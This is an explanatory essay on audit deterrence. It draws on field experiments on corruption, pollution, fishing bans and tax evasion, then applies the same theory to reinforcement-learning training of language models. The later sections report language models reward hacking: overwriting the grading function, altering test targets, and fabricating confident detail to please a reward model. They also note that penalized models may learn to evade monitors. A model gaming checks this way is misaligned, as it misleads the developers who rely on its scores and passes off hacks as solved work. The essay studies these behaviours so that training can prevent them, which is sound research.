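*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant in 2003 and 2004. Village officials bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what they had spent. The national audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects, but 283 of the villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

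To measure theft, engineers dug samples from each finished road, estimated what it should have cost at local prices and wages, and compared this with the village's accounts. They also built test roads to measure how much material is normally lost during construction. The missing share of reported spending was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, although one estimate is only 4.8 points and not statistically significant.

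The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. Missing spending fell as much where the auditors came only after the road was finished as where they also came during construction.

Even so, a 25-fold increase in the audit rate removed less than a third of the missing money. When an audit is certain, the honesty condition becomes S ≥ g, so officials who still stole must have expected to lose less than they took. This may be because auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly faults of procedure, such as missing receipts, which don't prove theft. Village officials were also rarely prosecuted, and those caught stealing usually just had to return the money in public.

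Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head was up for re-election within two years. These heads had more to lose, and the theory predicts that an audit that is sure to happen deters more when the penalty is larger. But elections were not assigned by the lottery, so villages with elections soon may have differed in other ways.

Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. The auditors did not check for this, so officials may have replaced some of the theft with favoritism, which was less profitable.

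In Brazil, a smaller change in audit risk had a larger estimated effect, but the two countries' figures measure different things, so they do not show that Brazilian officials are more responsive. In 2009, the federal audit office told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) estimates that the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 points.

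The extra audit risk had no detectable effect on the quality of basic health care in Brazil, or on whether cash benefits went to eligible families. In *Government Audits*, a survey of such studies, Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli (2023) attribute the health care result to the government's inability to establish who was responsible for poor service. If nobody can be held responsible, S is close to zero and a higher audit rate adds almost no deterrence.

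### Checking the auditors

Auditors can also file false reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher.

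A two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

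The regulator had the same powers over both groups of plants, but its chance of hearing about a violation differed. The plants' response therefore supports the theory's claim that the detection rate matters. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the random checks, because the way auditors were assigned and paid changed at the same time.

### Predictable visits and hidden fish

Every September, Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, while it reproduces. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency in 2015 to vary how inspectors enforced the ban at street markets. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake, about 900 times in all.

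The experiment covered 106 groups of fish vendors, who move together between markets on fixed days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the groups. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of these to visits on a regular schedule, such as every Tuesday morning, and 44 to visits on varying days. They separately varied the number of visits, with some groups inspected once a week and others twice.

| Inspections | Change in the share of stalls selling hake, compared with no inspections |
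|---|---|
| Regular schedule | −6 points (not significant) |
| Varying schedule | −19 points |
| Twice a week | −7 points (not significant) |
| Once a week | −16 points |

The difference between regular and varying schedules is statistically significant and consistent with the evidence from nursing homes, where staff also learned when to expect inspectors. Vendors inspected on a regular schedule could sell hake at the markets that inspectors did not visit. The records suggest that they did, but this evidence is weaker because the agency, not the researchers, chose which market in each group to inspect.

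The second comparison is more surprising, since twice as many visits seem to have had less effect. This difference could easily be due to chance, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak offer an explanation that fits what else the shoppers saw. Vendors hid hake behind the stall, or put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it before the ban, an excuse that inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were using one of these tricks, compared with none in markets far from any inspections.

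In their model, each inspection raises the vendor's estimate of the audit rate but also reveals what inspectors overlook. Suppose that selling hake brings in 100, the fine is 1,800 and the vendor expects an inspection one day in ten. The expected fine of 180 deters open sales. If the vendor then learns to avoid 70% of fines at a cost of 10, the expected fine falls to 54 and hidden sales bring an average profit of 36. An audit rate of 5.6% was enough to prevent open sales, but preventing hidden ones takes 16.7%.

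The case for fewer visits holds only while vendors are still learning the tricks. In the model, vendors who know them all sell less when inspections are more frequent, but a one-month experiment was too short to reach that stage. An inspector could also counter the tricks directly, for example by refusing frozen hake as an excuse.

Letters, leaflets and posters asking shoppers not to buy hake in September cost less than inspections and worked nearly as well, reducing open sales by 13 points, compared with 18 for inspections. Vendors did not respond to the campaign by hiding their fish, presumably because there is little point in hiding it from customers. In the honesty condition, the campaign reduced g instead of raising pS.

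### Enforcing in a set order

When an authority can punish only a few people, whether each person complies may depend on what they expect others to do. Suppose that 100 people each owe a tax of 100, and the authority can see who has not paid but can pursue only ten of them, each of whom would lose 400. If everyone else pays, a person who refuses is certain to lose 400, which is more than the tax. If nobody pays, each person has a one in ten chance of being pursued and an expected loss of 40, which is less than the tax. Universal payment and universal refusal are therefore both stable.

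The authority can remove the bad outcome by announcing the order in which it will pursue people who refuse. The first ten on the list would certainly be pursued if they refused, so they pay. The next ten can work this out and see that they are now first in line, so they pay too. The same reasoning continues down to the hundredth person. Unlike the announced groups, which concentrate audits on a few people, the list can make everyone comply.

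Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, tested this idea in the laboratory. Participants came much closer to the predicted compliance when they could see how those ahead of them had behaved. In theory, being told this should not matter when there are many people, since they can work it out. The experiment suggests that an authority that uses such a list should publish the results as it goes.

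The same economists later tried the method on 13,432 property taxpayers in a district of Lima. The district threatened a small batch of people at a time and moved on as they paid, and the researchers estimate that this raised revenue.

The method suits unpaid taxes better than false reports. When a taxpayer pays, the authority keeps its capacity for the next person. But if an inspector has to audit a report to learn whether it is true, even an honest claimant uses up an audit, so one with only ten audits cannot threaten 100 people in turn.

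### Certainty and severity

None of these experiments varied the size of the penalty. Most research on penalty size concerns crime, and it generally finds that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found strong evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime, but little evidence that making long prison sentences longer deters enough crime to justify the cost. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's 2017 review, *Criminal Deterrence*, similarly found that crime responds to the number of police, with much less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

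This seems to contradict Becker, who argued that doubling the penalty deters at least as well as doubling the chance of punishment unless offenders enjoy risk. But doubling a sentence does not double the penalty for people who discount the distant future. If an offender cares about each year in prison only 80% as much as the year before, doubling a ten-year sentence raises the expected penalty by about 11%, while doubling the chance of receiving it raises the expected penalty by 100%. Offenders may also not know that the sentence has changed.

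The effects of the likelihood and severity of punishment are hard to measure separately outside a laboratory. Longer sentences keep offenders in prison, so crime can fall even if nobody is deterred. Cities often hire police because crime is rising, which can make it look as though police cause crime. Extra police also stop some crimes simply by being present. And if courts convict less often when penalties are severe, a harsher law raises the penalty but lowers the chance of receiving it.

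In 2006, the Italian government released thousands of prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Two people released on the same day could therefore face very different penalties for the same crime, which came close to isolating the effect of severity. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found in 2009 that each extra month of threatened prison time reduced reoffending by about 1.3%. Harsher penalties therefore do deter, at least when people know exactly what they face.

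In a laboratory experiment, as in the training of a language model, the experimenter can set both the size of the penalty and the chance of a check. In Lana Friesen's 2012 experiment, which used cash fines for breaking a rule, raising the fine deterred participants more than an equivalent increase in the chance of a check, as theory predicts for people who dislike risk. Participants knew both numbers and paid any fine immediately, which helps explain why the result differs from the research on crime. Fines for false reports resemble the fines in Friesen's experiment more than long prison sentences do, but claimants outside a laboratory rarely know the audit rate.

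### Why people evade so little tax

American income tax is a severe test of the simple theory. According to its 2024 *Data Book*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited about 0.4% of the individual returns filed for tax years 2014 to 2022. The usual penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 75% for proven fraud. Someone caught evading a dollar of tax therefore usually pays $1.20, including the tax itself, so the expected loss is about half a cent.

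By the honesty condition, the IRS would have to audit 83% of returns to deter evasion with the 20% penalty, or 57% with the fraud penalty. At the actual audit rate, the condition implies that everyone would evade as much as they can. Yet the IRS estimates that Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. Its estimate for 2001 was close to 84%, so compliance has not collapsed even though audits are now only about a quarter as common as in the mid-1990s.

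Dislike of risk cannot explain this. A person who evades $5,000 in tax has a 249 in 250 chance of keeping it and a 1 in 250 chance of paying the tax plus a $1,000 penalty. They would refuse that gamble only if they minded losing $1,000 about 249 times as much as they enjoyed gaining $5,000.

The best explanation for most of the gap is that the chance of being caught is higher than the audit rate. Employers and banks report what they pay people, and a computer can compare their figures with each tax return. A worker who leaves out wages is almost certain to be caught, even without an audit. With p close to 100%, a penalty of $1.20 per dollar is enough to deter this. The IRS estimates that people fail to report only about 1% of wages, on which employers also withhold tax, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports.

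A large experiment in Denmark found the same contrast. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) had the tax authority thoroughly audit a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others reported, and on around 40% of the income that no one else reported. Since others reported about 95% of all income, the overall evasion rate was about 2%.

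The next year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning of a 50% or a 100% chance of an audit. The letters raised self-reported income, and the stronger warning had the larger effect. Past audits also raised self-reported income. Neither the letters nor past audits changed the income that others reported, where there was almost no evasion to deter. Higher tax rates, which make evasion more profitable, increased evasion slightly. The theory predicts these responses once it allows for both kinds of income. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), the finding shows that low evasion in rich countries is due more to reporting by others than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

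Reports from third parties explain only part of why people declare their income. Danes declared about 60% of the income that only they knew about, and Americans declare about 45% of theirs, although the simple condition predicts that they would declare almost none.

People may report honestly because they overestimate the risk of an audit. But someone who believed the American audit rate was 20%, or 50 times the true figure, would still expect to lose only 24 cents for each dollar evaded. Overestimation can explain honesty only if people also expect a much larger penalty than the usual one. The Italian firms that appeared to fear losing six times what they underreported may be an example.

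Warnings about audits may also work when taxpayers do not calculate their risk. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues report on letters sent to more than 20,000 firms in Uruguay. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but those told of a higher audit rate did not pay more than those told of a lower one. Many firms had overestimated the rate, so the letters gave them less reason to fear an audit, yet they still paid more. The Danish letters had a larger effect when they announced a higher rate, but the rates were 50% and 100%, a difference that is much harder to ignore.

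The remaining explanation is that some people are honest whatever the risk. The clearest evidence comes from a local church tax in Germany that nobody enforced. Nadja Dwenger, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found in 2016 that about a fifth of those who owed it paid in full. People may be more or less honest in other settings, since church members may feel unusually loyal or may regard the payment as a donation. Laboratory results also support the explanation. In Henderson's experiment, for instance, the great majority of people did not cheat even without audits.

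Honesty of this kind reduces the inspector's losses from a low audit rate, but it does not lower the rate needed to deter everyone else. In the benefit example, if 60% of ineligible people would never lie, the office would still have to audit 25% of claims to deter the other 40%, but if it audited fewer, only that 40% would file false claims. This may be why tax authorities can leave so much income almost unaudited without losing most of the revenue from it.

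### Where audits have little effect

An extra audit can be a waste of money even if people respond to incentives. Cuneo and colleagues argue that its value depends on how much abuse there is to find and on whether the government can do anything about it. If a local official is abusing public money with probability a, the government succeeds in punishing a discovered abuse with probability e, and it recovers an amount k when it succeeds, then an audit that costs c is worthwhile if

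**aek > c.**

Effective governments tend to have a high e but a low a, and ineffective ones the reverse. Suppose that k is 1,000 and an audit costs 100:

| Government | Chance of abuse | Chance of successful punishment | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 80 |
| Middling | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| Strong | 5% | 90% | 45 |

Only the middling government should pay for the audit. Most of the studies in the survey come from countries with such governments, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, and most find that audits help. In Argentina, for example, the prices hospitals paid for medical supplies fell by 15% in the first nine months of a crackdown on corruption.

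Cuneo and colleagues studied local governments in New York State from 2001 to 2019 to see what audits do under a strong government. A local government that spends more than a set amount of federal money in a year ($750,000 since 2015) must hire an outside firm to audit it. Crossing this limit raised the chance of an audit by 21 to 28 percentage points, and local governments just above it should otherwise resemble those just below. The researchers compared the budgets of 271 local governments that came close to the limit at some point and found no effect of audits on taxes, revenue or spending. Many of the audit reports listed no problems, and the rest listed mostly paperwork errors.

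However, budgets are a rather crude measure of theft. If an audit stopped an official from stealing 1% of a road fund, total spending on roads might not change. Olken had to dig up roads in Java to detect theft.

The formula also leaves out deterrence, because it treats the chance of abuse as fixed. Cuneo and colleagues defend this assumption for a single extra audit, because one more is unlikely to change how officials in general behave, and they do not suggest abolishing audits. But if abuse is rare because officials expect audits, a government that judged its audits by what they recovered would cut them too far. In the earlier benefit example with commitment, the audits recover nothing, but without them false claims would cost the office 40,000.

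Audits can also do harm. Audits of public purchasing in Chile led agencies to hold fewer open auctions and use less transparent procedures that auditors were less likely to examine. In the United States, closer oversight of public projects has caused delays.

Very little evidence comes from the weakest governments. The survey's main example is a set of aid projects run by the World Bank and the Kenyan government, where a detailed audit uncovered serious irregularities but did not improve matters because nobody could act on its findings. Cuneo and colleagues advise such governments to establish independent courts and media before they spend more on audits.

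## How an audit penalty reaches a language model in training

A developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning can choose both the audit rate and the penalty, and has no commitment problem, because a program carries out the audits. A quick automatic check, such as running a few tests on the model's code, scores every answer. A more reliable check, such as running a complete set of tests, may take too much computing time to use on every answer, but the developer can run it on some of the answers that passed the quick check and reduce the reward of any that fail.

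An answer that passes the quick check but would fail the thorough one is a hack, the counterpart of a false report. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built *Countdown-Code* to study hacks. The model receives several numbers and must combine them into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression and the target into a file, and a test compares the two. The model can pass without solving the problem by replacing the target with the value of its expression. In *Steering RL Training*, the model is given programming problems from the website LeetCode and can pass by overwriting the function that grades it. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, learned to do this within about 100 training steps in every run.

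The developer can't identify hacks from the routine check's scores, however many it collects. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases in which the same answers pass, but the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other. Training would run identically in both, so the developer couldn't tell from its records which case it was in. Any adjustment that made hacks rarer in one case would make correct answers rarer in the other. The developer therefore needs other information about which answers are correct, which audits can supply.

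### How GRPO scores an answer

The experiments in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model answers each question several times. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage. Shao and colleagues used 64 answers per question, but Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 or 16 as the usual choice.

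In *Countdown-Code*, an answer that passes the test earns 1.2, and one that fails but follows the required format earns 0.2. Suppose four of a group's eight answers are hacks that pass, and the other four fail but follow the format. The average reward is 0.7, so each hack is 0.5 above it and each failure is 0.5 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.53 gives the hacks an advantage of +0.94 and the failures −0.94. If all eight answers were hacks, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

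Dividing by the standard deviation is controversial. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, because the rewards for its answers to each of these questions vary little. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bias and leaves the division out of its version of the algorithm. The textbook notes that without the division, questions with only a few correct answers count for less, even though they can be valuable for learning.

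### A cap on the penalty

The division also limits how much a fine can achieve. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight earn the same reward and a caught hack earns D less. The hack's reward is 7D/8 below the group's average, and the standard deviation is D/√8. The hack's advantage is therefore −7/√8, or about −2.47, whatever the size of D. Any differences among the other seven rewards increase the spread and bring the advantage closer to zero. For a group of K answers, the lowest possible advantage is

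**−(K − 1)/√K.**

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. For 16 answers, the bound is −3.75. Some versions of GRPO calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which changes the bound for eight answers to −2.65.

The table shows what happens in the earlier group of four hacks and four failures when an audit catches one of the hacks.

| Reward of the caught hack | Its advantage | Advantage of each uncaught hack | Advantage of each failure |
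|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (no audit) | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0.2 | −0.72 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| −0.8 | −1.77 | +1.06 | −0.35 |
| −5.94 | −2.42 | +0.59 | +0.17 |
| −1,000 | −2.47 | +0.36 | +0.35 |

Lowering the caught hack's reward from −5.94 to −1,000 hardly changes its advantage. It reduces the advantages of the uncaught hacks, but these remain above zero, so training still reinforces those hacks.

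This weakens Becker's case for rare checks and large penalties. In a group with one hack and seven failures, the hack has an advantage of +2.47 if it escapes an audit and −2.47 if it doesn't, no matter how large the fine. The gain in the honesty condition is therefore 2.47 and the penalty is fixed at 4.95, so the developer has to audit at least half of such hacks to stop training from reinforcing them on average.

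If a developer audits only some passes, dividing the penalty by the audit rate keeps the average reward for hacking the same as under full auditing, but it changes the average advantage. Suppose the penalty under full auditing is 2, which lowers a hack's reward from 1.2 to −0.8. At an audit rate of 28%, the penalty becomes 2/0.28, or 7.14, and a caught hack earns −5.94. Li and colleagues measure the push toward hacking by adding up the hacks' advantages and dividing by the size of the group. For the group with four hacks, this push is +0.47 without audits and −0.47 if the developer audits every pass. With the larger penalty and a 28% audit rate, it is +0.02, so training would neither reinforce hacking much nor discourage it. With a 1% audit rate and a penalty 100 times as large, it would be +0.44, almost the same as without audits.

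Li and colleagues show that without the division, the average update depends on audits only through the expected penalty pS, which is the audit rate times the reduction in reward. In the example, the push is therefore −0.25 whether the developer audits everything or audits 28% with scaled-up fines. Very large fines may still not have their full effect, because training programs usually limit the size of each update.

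### Reversing the push

The penalty S must also exceed the gain g from a hack. Let a be the reward for a passing answer and b the reward for a well-formed failure. A developer might simply give a caught hack the reward b, since it is a failure. This takes back the gain but adds no fine, so S only equals g. Even if audits were certain, a false report would then do no worse than an honest failure, as when the benefit office could only recover its money. If the developer audited all four hacks in the example, every answer would have a reward of 0.2 and an advantage of zero, so training would stop reinforcing the hacks but wouldn't make them rarer.

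Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack the reward

**2b − a,**

which is as far below b as the passing reward is above it. They call this the reflected penalty. It equals −0.8 in *Countdown-Code*, where a is 1.2 and b is 0.2, and −2.5 in the LeetCode environment, where a is 3.5 and b is 0.5. In the group of four hacks and four failures, an audit of every pass turns the hacks' advantage from +0.94 into −0.94 and the failures' from −0.94 into +0.94. The audit therefore discourages hacking exactly as strongly as training would otherwise have encouraged it.

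The reversal is exact only if every passing answer is a hack and every other answer earns b. In such a group, when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, any reward for the hacks that is clearly below b has practically the same effect. In one LeetCode run, a reward of −0.25 for caught hacks worked as well as −2.5.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

An uncaught hack gains most when few other answers to the same question pass, because its reward is then furthest above the group's average. The table gives the advantage of each passing answer in a group of eight when the answers that don't pass all earn b.

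| Passing answers | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 |
| 2 | +1.62 |
| 4 | +0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 |
| 8 | 0 |

With the reflected penalty, auditing every hack in a group flips the sign of these advantages. Each audit therefore changes a hack's advantage by 4.95 if the hack is the only pass, but by only 0.71 if it is one of seven passes. The same pattern holds without the division, but the differences are smaller.

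Li and colleagues therefore sort the groups by how many answers pass and audit whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until they have used up a budget set as a fraction of all passes. If the next group has more passes than the remaining budget allows, they audit it with a probability chosen so that the expected number of audited passes equals the budget.

Suppose there are four groups with one, two, four and seven passes, all of them hacks, and the developer can check only four of the 14. Without audits, the hacks' advantages add up to +11.9. If each group has the same 29% chance of an audit, the average total is still +5.1. If the developer always audits the first two groups and audits the third with a probability of 25%, the average total falls to −1.4. Both plans check four passes on average, but only the second discourages hacking overall.

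This rule creates the weakest push toward hacking of any rule that audits whole groups, chooses them only by their number of passes, and gives every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that a check is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few. This assumption could fail if the passes in low-pass groups were mostly correct answers to hard questions. The rule was the best of its kind in 123 of 144 comparisons based on snapshots of real training, and extremely close to the best in the other 21.

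### Results in two environments

Li and colleagues started from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their answers and trained them for another 40 steps. In the LeetCode environment, they trained Qwen3-4B on 16 answers per problem and checked a third of the passes. The table shows how common hacks were in the last ten steps. The first row comes from a single run, and the other rows give the range over three runs.

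| Passes audited | Reward of a caught hack | Hacks as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third, chosen one by one at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, in randomly chosen groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes removed hacking within about ten steps, while random audits with the same penalty and budget rule barely reduced it. The targeted audits also used about half as many checks, roughly 1,350 per run compared with 2,575, because the budget was a fraction of the passes and shrank as hacks disappeared. During the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of the random checks.

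The last row shows that the size of the penalty matters even when audits are certain. When caught hacks only earned the reward for failure, some hacking remained in all three runs, as the honesty condition would suggest when the penalty equals the gain. Targeting audits didn't help with this smaller penalty either. Checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left hacks at 46% of answers, compared with 42% for eight random groups. By then, hacking had spread to groups with many passes, which the targeted audits didn't reach.

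The costly check missed some of the behavior the developer wanted to prevent, because an answer that overwrites the grading function and also solves the problem passes both checks and keeps its reward. By the end of training with random-group audits, 84% to 95% of answers overwrote the function, far more than the share that were hacks. With targeted audits, fewer than 0.4% overwrote it. On new problems, models trained with random-group audits hacked 49% to 62% of the time, and those trained with targeted audits at most 0.3%. The two kinds of model solved about equally many of these problems.

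In *Countdown-Code*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on eight answers per question, with an audit budget of 28% of the passes. Targeted audits reduced hacks to 0.1% of answers in the first run. In the only run with randomly chosen groups, hacks rose to 50%, and the share of new problems the model solved was 5.3 percentage points lower.

Targeting can't fully replace audits. In the LeetCode environment, a budget of 20% of passes was enough to suppress hacking, but with a 10% budget, hacks still made up 40% to 45% of answers. A heavier penalty, with a reward of −11.5 for caught hacks, reduced hacking to 2% about halfway through training, but it then rose again to 45%. Multiplying the change in the audited answers' advantages by about three, after GRPO had divided by the standard deviation, worked at 10%. The cap no longer applied, and hacks fell to 0.04% of answers in the one run that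 tried this, which used a third as many checks as the original budget. A developer can therefore make up for rare audits with larger penalties, if the increase comes after the division.

The theory correctly predicted whether hacking would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs, based on the sign of the total push toward hacking that Li and colleagues calculated for the start of training. They had recorded 16 of the predictions before the runs began, and 13 of those were right. The size of the push was less predictive. One rule made the push more strongly negative than the low-pass rule did, but it ended with more hacking, 48% of answers compared with 31%.

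### Scaled-up fines and accuracy

Two ways of penalizing hacks more heavily under random audits suppressed hacking in *Countdown-Code*, but the resulting models solved fewer problems. One was to multiply fines by one over the audit rate and train without dividing by the standard deviation. Hacks fell below 1% of answers in all three runs. But on new problems, these models were correct 6 to 12 percentage points less often than models trained with low-pass audits, for about the same number of checks. In a single run that kept the division by the standard deviation, hacks still made up 19% of answers at the end, as expected from the cap on the penalty.

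The second method, which Nazmus Sakib and colleagues proposed in October 2026, audits whole groups at random. It calculates how the audit changes each answer's advantage and divides that change by the audit rate. This avoids the cap, and the average update is the same as if the developer had audited everything. At the end, 0.4% to 2.2% of answers were hacks, but accuracy on new problems was 8 to 11.5 points lower than with low-pass audits.

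The target of these methods can't explain the loss, because models trained with a full audit were within about two points of those trained with low-pass audits, which needed 28% as many checks. Random audits with multiplied penalties give the right update on average, but individual updates vary widely, and a model learns from each one in turn. When Li and colleagues kept the second method but audited groups with few passes more often, the model regained 6.8 points and came within about one point of the low-pass rule. This result comes from a single run, and they haven't identified which part of the randomness causes the loss.

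A developer who could tell in advance which audits would matter could use far fewer checks. In one run, a rule that used the correct labels to choose its audits matched the low-pass rule with 648 checks instead of 1,403.

### Correcting the update directly

Moya and colleagues leave the rewards unchanged and correct the model's parameters after each training step. They use the hacks that audits find to estimate which parameter change would make hacks more common, again weighting each audited hack by the inverse of the audit rate. They remove the part of this change that would affect how often answers pass, then move the parameters in the opposite direction. If the correction makes hacks rarer without changing the overall pass rate, correct answers must become more common.

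They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the partial check covered only the last pair. Every question came with a hint whose last pair was right and whose other digits contained an error, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model passed the partial check 69.5% of the time and was correct 30.5% of the time. After 20 rounds of training without audits, it passed 99.4% of the time and was correct 2.2% of the time.

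With audits, the model learned the task instead. The table gives averages over five runs on new questions. The last column shows results for a simpler version of the correction that isn't designed to protect the pass rate.

| Audit rate for passing answers | Correct answers | Hacks | Correct answers with the simpler correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 97.2% | – |
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% |
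| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% |

Each run needed an average of 72 audits at the 25% rate, compared with 293 at the full rate. This reduction made little difference partly because Moya and colleagues make the correction at least as large as the training step it opposes, however few hacks the audits find. Auditing a quarter of the answers may also have been enough because copying the hint was such an obvious hack that any audited example was likely to resemble the rest.

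Protecting the pass rate helped the model learn faster. With full audits, the model was correct 85% of the time after five rounds, compared with 66% with the simpler correction. By the end, however, the simpler correction did slightly better at every audit rate.

Li and colleagues had much less success with the method in *Countdown-Code*. The original form ruined the model within one step, so they adapted it to their training program. Hacks then rose from about a quarter of answers to 65%. With the simpler correction, hacks fell to 15%, still far above the 0.1% with low-pass audits. They point out that the check used at every step keeps rewarding hacks, and the correction has to outweigh that reward. The results are weak evidence against the method, because the original's mathematical guarantees don't cover the adapted version and they did only one run of each kind. But the results do show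 that success on the digit task may not carry over to other tasks.

### If the costly check makes mistakes

All these results depend on the assumption that the costly audit always shows whether a passing answer is correct. Both groups of researchers also assume that the cheap check never rejects a correct answer. In their experiments, the audit was cheap enough to run on every answer, which let them measure hacking precisely. Neither group has tested a truly expensive check, such as a review by human experts, and such checks are more likely to be wrong.

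Random misses would weaken the penalty as they do for human claimants, but a check that always misses the same kind of hack causes a more serious problem. The penalty for that hack is zero at any audit rate, so training would continue to reinforce it while making other hacks rarer. Li and colleagues warn that training would push a model toward such blind spots. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) similarly notes that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects could teach a model to evade the monitor.

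False alarms could be especially harmful under the low-pass rule, which gives priority for audits to groups like the following. If only one of eight answers solves a hard problem, that answer has an advantage of +2.47 and is the only example of success the model can learn from. A mistaken audit would change that advantage to −2.47.

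## Frequent or severe: experiments in language-model training

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested whether the model that training produces depends only on the expected penalty, and found that frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. For example, auditing 2% of a model's answers with a fine of 50 carries the same expected penalty as auditing 20% with a fine of 5.

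### The same expected fine at three audit rates

The model in this experiment has 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, and it answers ordinary questions and requests. No program can test whether such answers are good, so a second network, called a reward model, scores them. It has learned from pairs of answers to predict which one is better, and reinforcement learning can exploit its mistakes. This reward model does not check facts and tends to give higher scores to confident detail. When asked about laws, novels and companies that don't exist, the trained model made up details 83% of the time before reinforcement learning and 97% of the time after it.

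An audit replaces the cheap score with a better one, the average from two larger reward models. Both scores are in standard deviations. Wang and colleagues call the excess of the cheap score over the better one "rent", after the economists' term for income that nothing of value backs. An answer that escapes an audit keeps its cheap score. An audited answer receives

better score − F × (rent − tolerance),

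where the fine applies only if the rent exceeds the tolerance. Before reinforcement learning, 10% of the model's answers exceeded it.

In the three main conditions, the expected fine (the audit rate times F) is 1. The researchers chose this level after short trial runs, in which it closed 44% of the gap in rent between no audits and full audits, while expected fines of 0.1 and 0.3 closed only 17% and 20%. They then trained the model for 600 steps per run, with two runs of the full-audit condition and three of each other condition. Two other language models judged whether the model's final answers were better than its answers before reinforcement learning.

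| Audits | F | Final answer preferred | Share of the gain in cheap score that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2%, random | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5%, random | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20%, random | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5%, random | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

The last figure is negative because the better score rose by more than the cheap one. Across the three rows with the same expected fine, a tenfold rise in the audit rate increased the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Nearly all of the increase came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Each run scored about 307,000 answers, so the gain per thousand audits was about 0.28 points at the 5% rate and only 0.08 at the 20% rate. A developer who pays for each audit might therefore stop at 5%.

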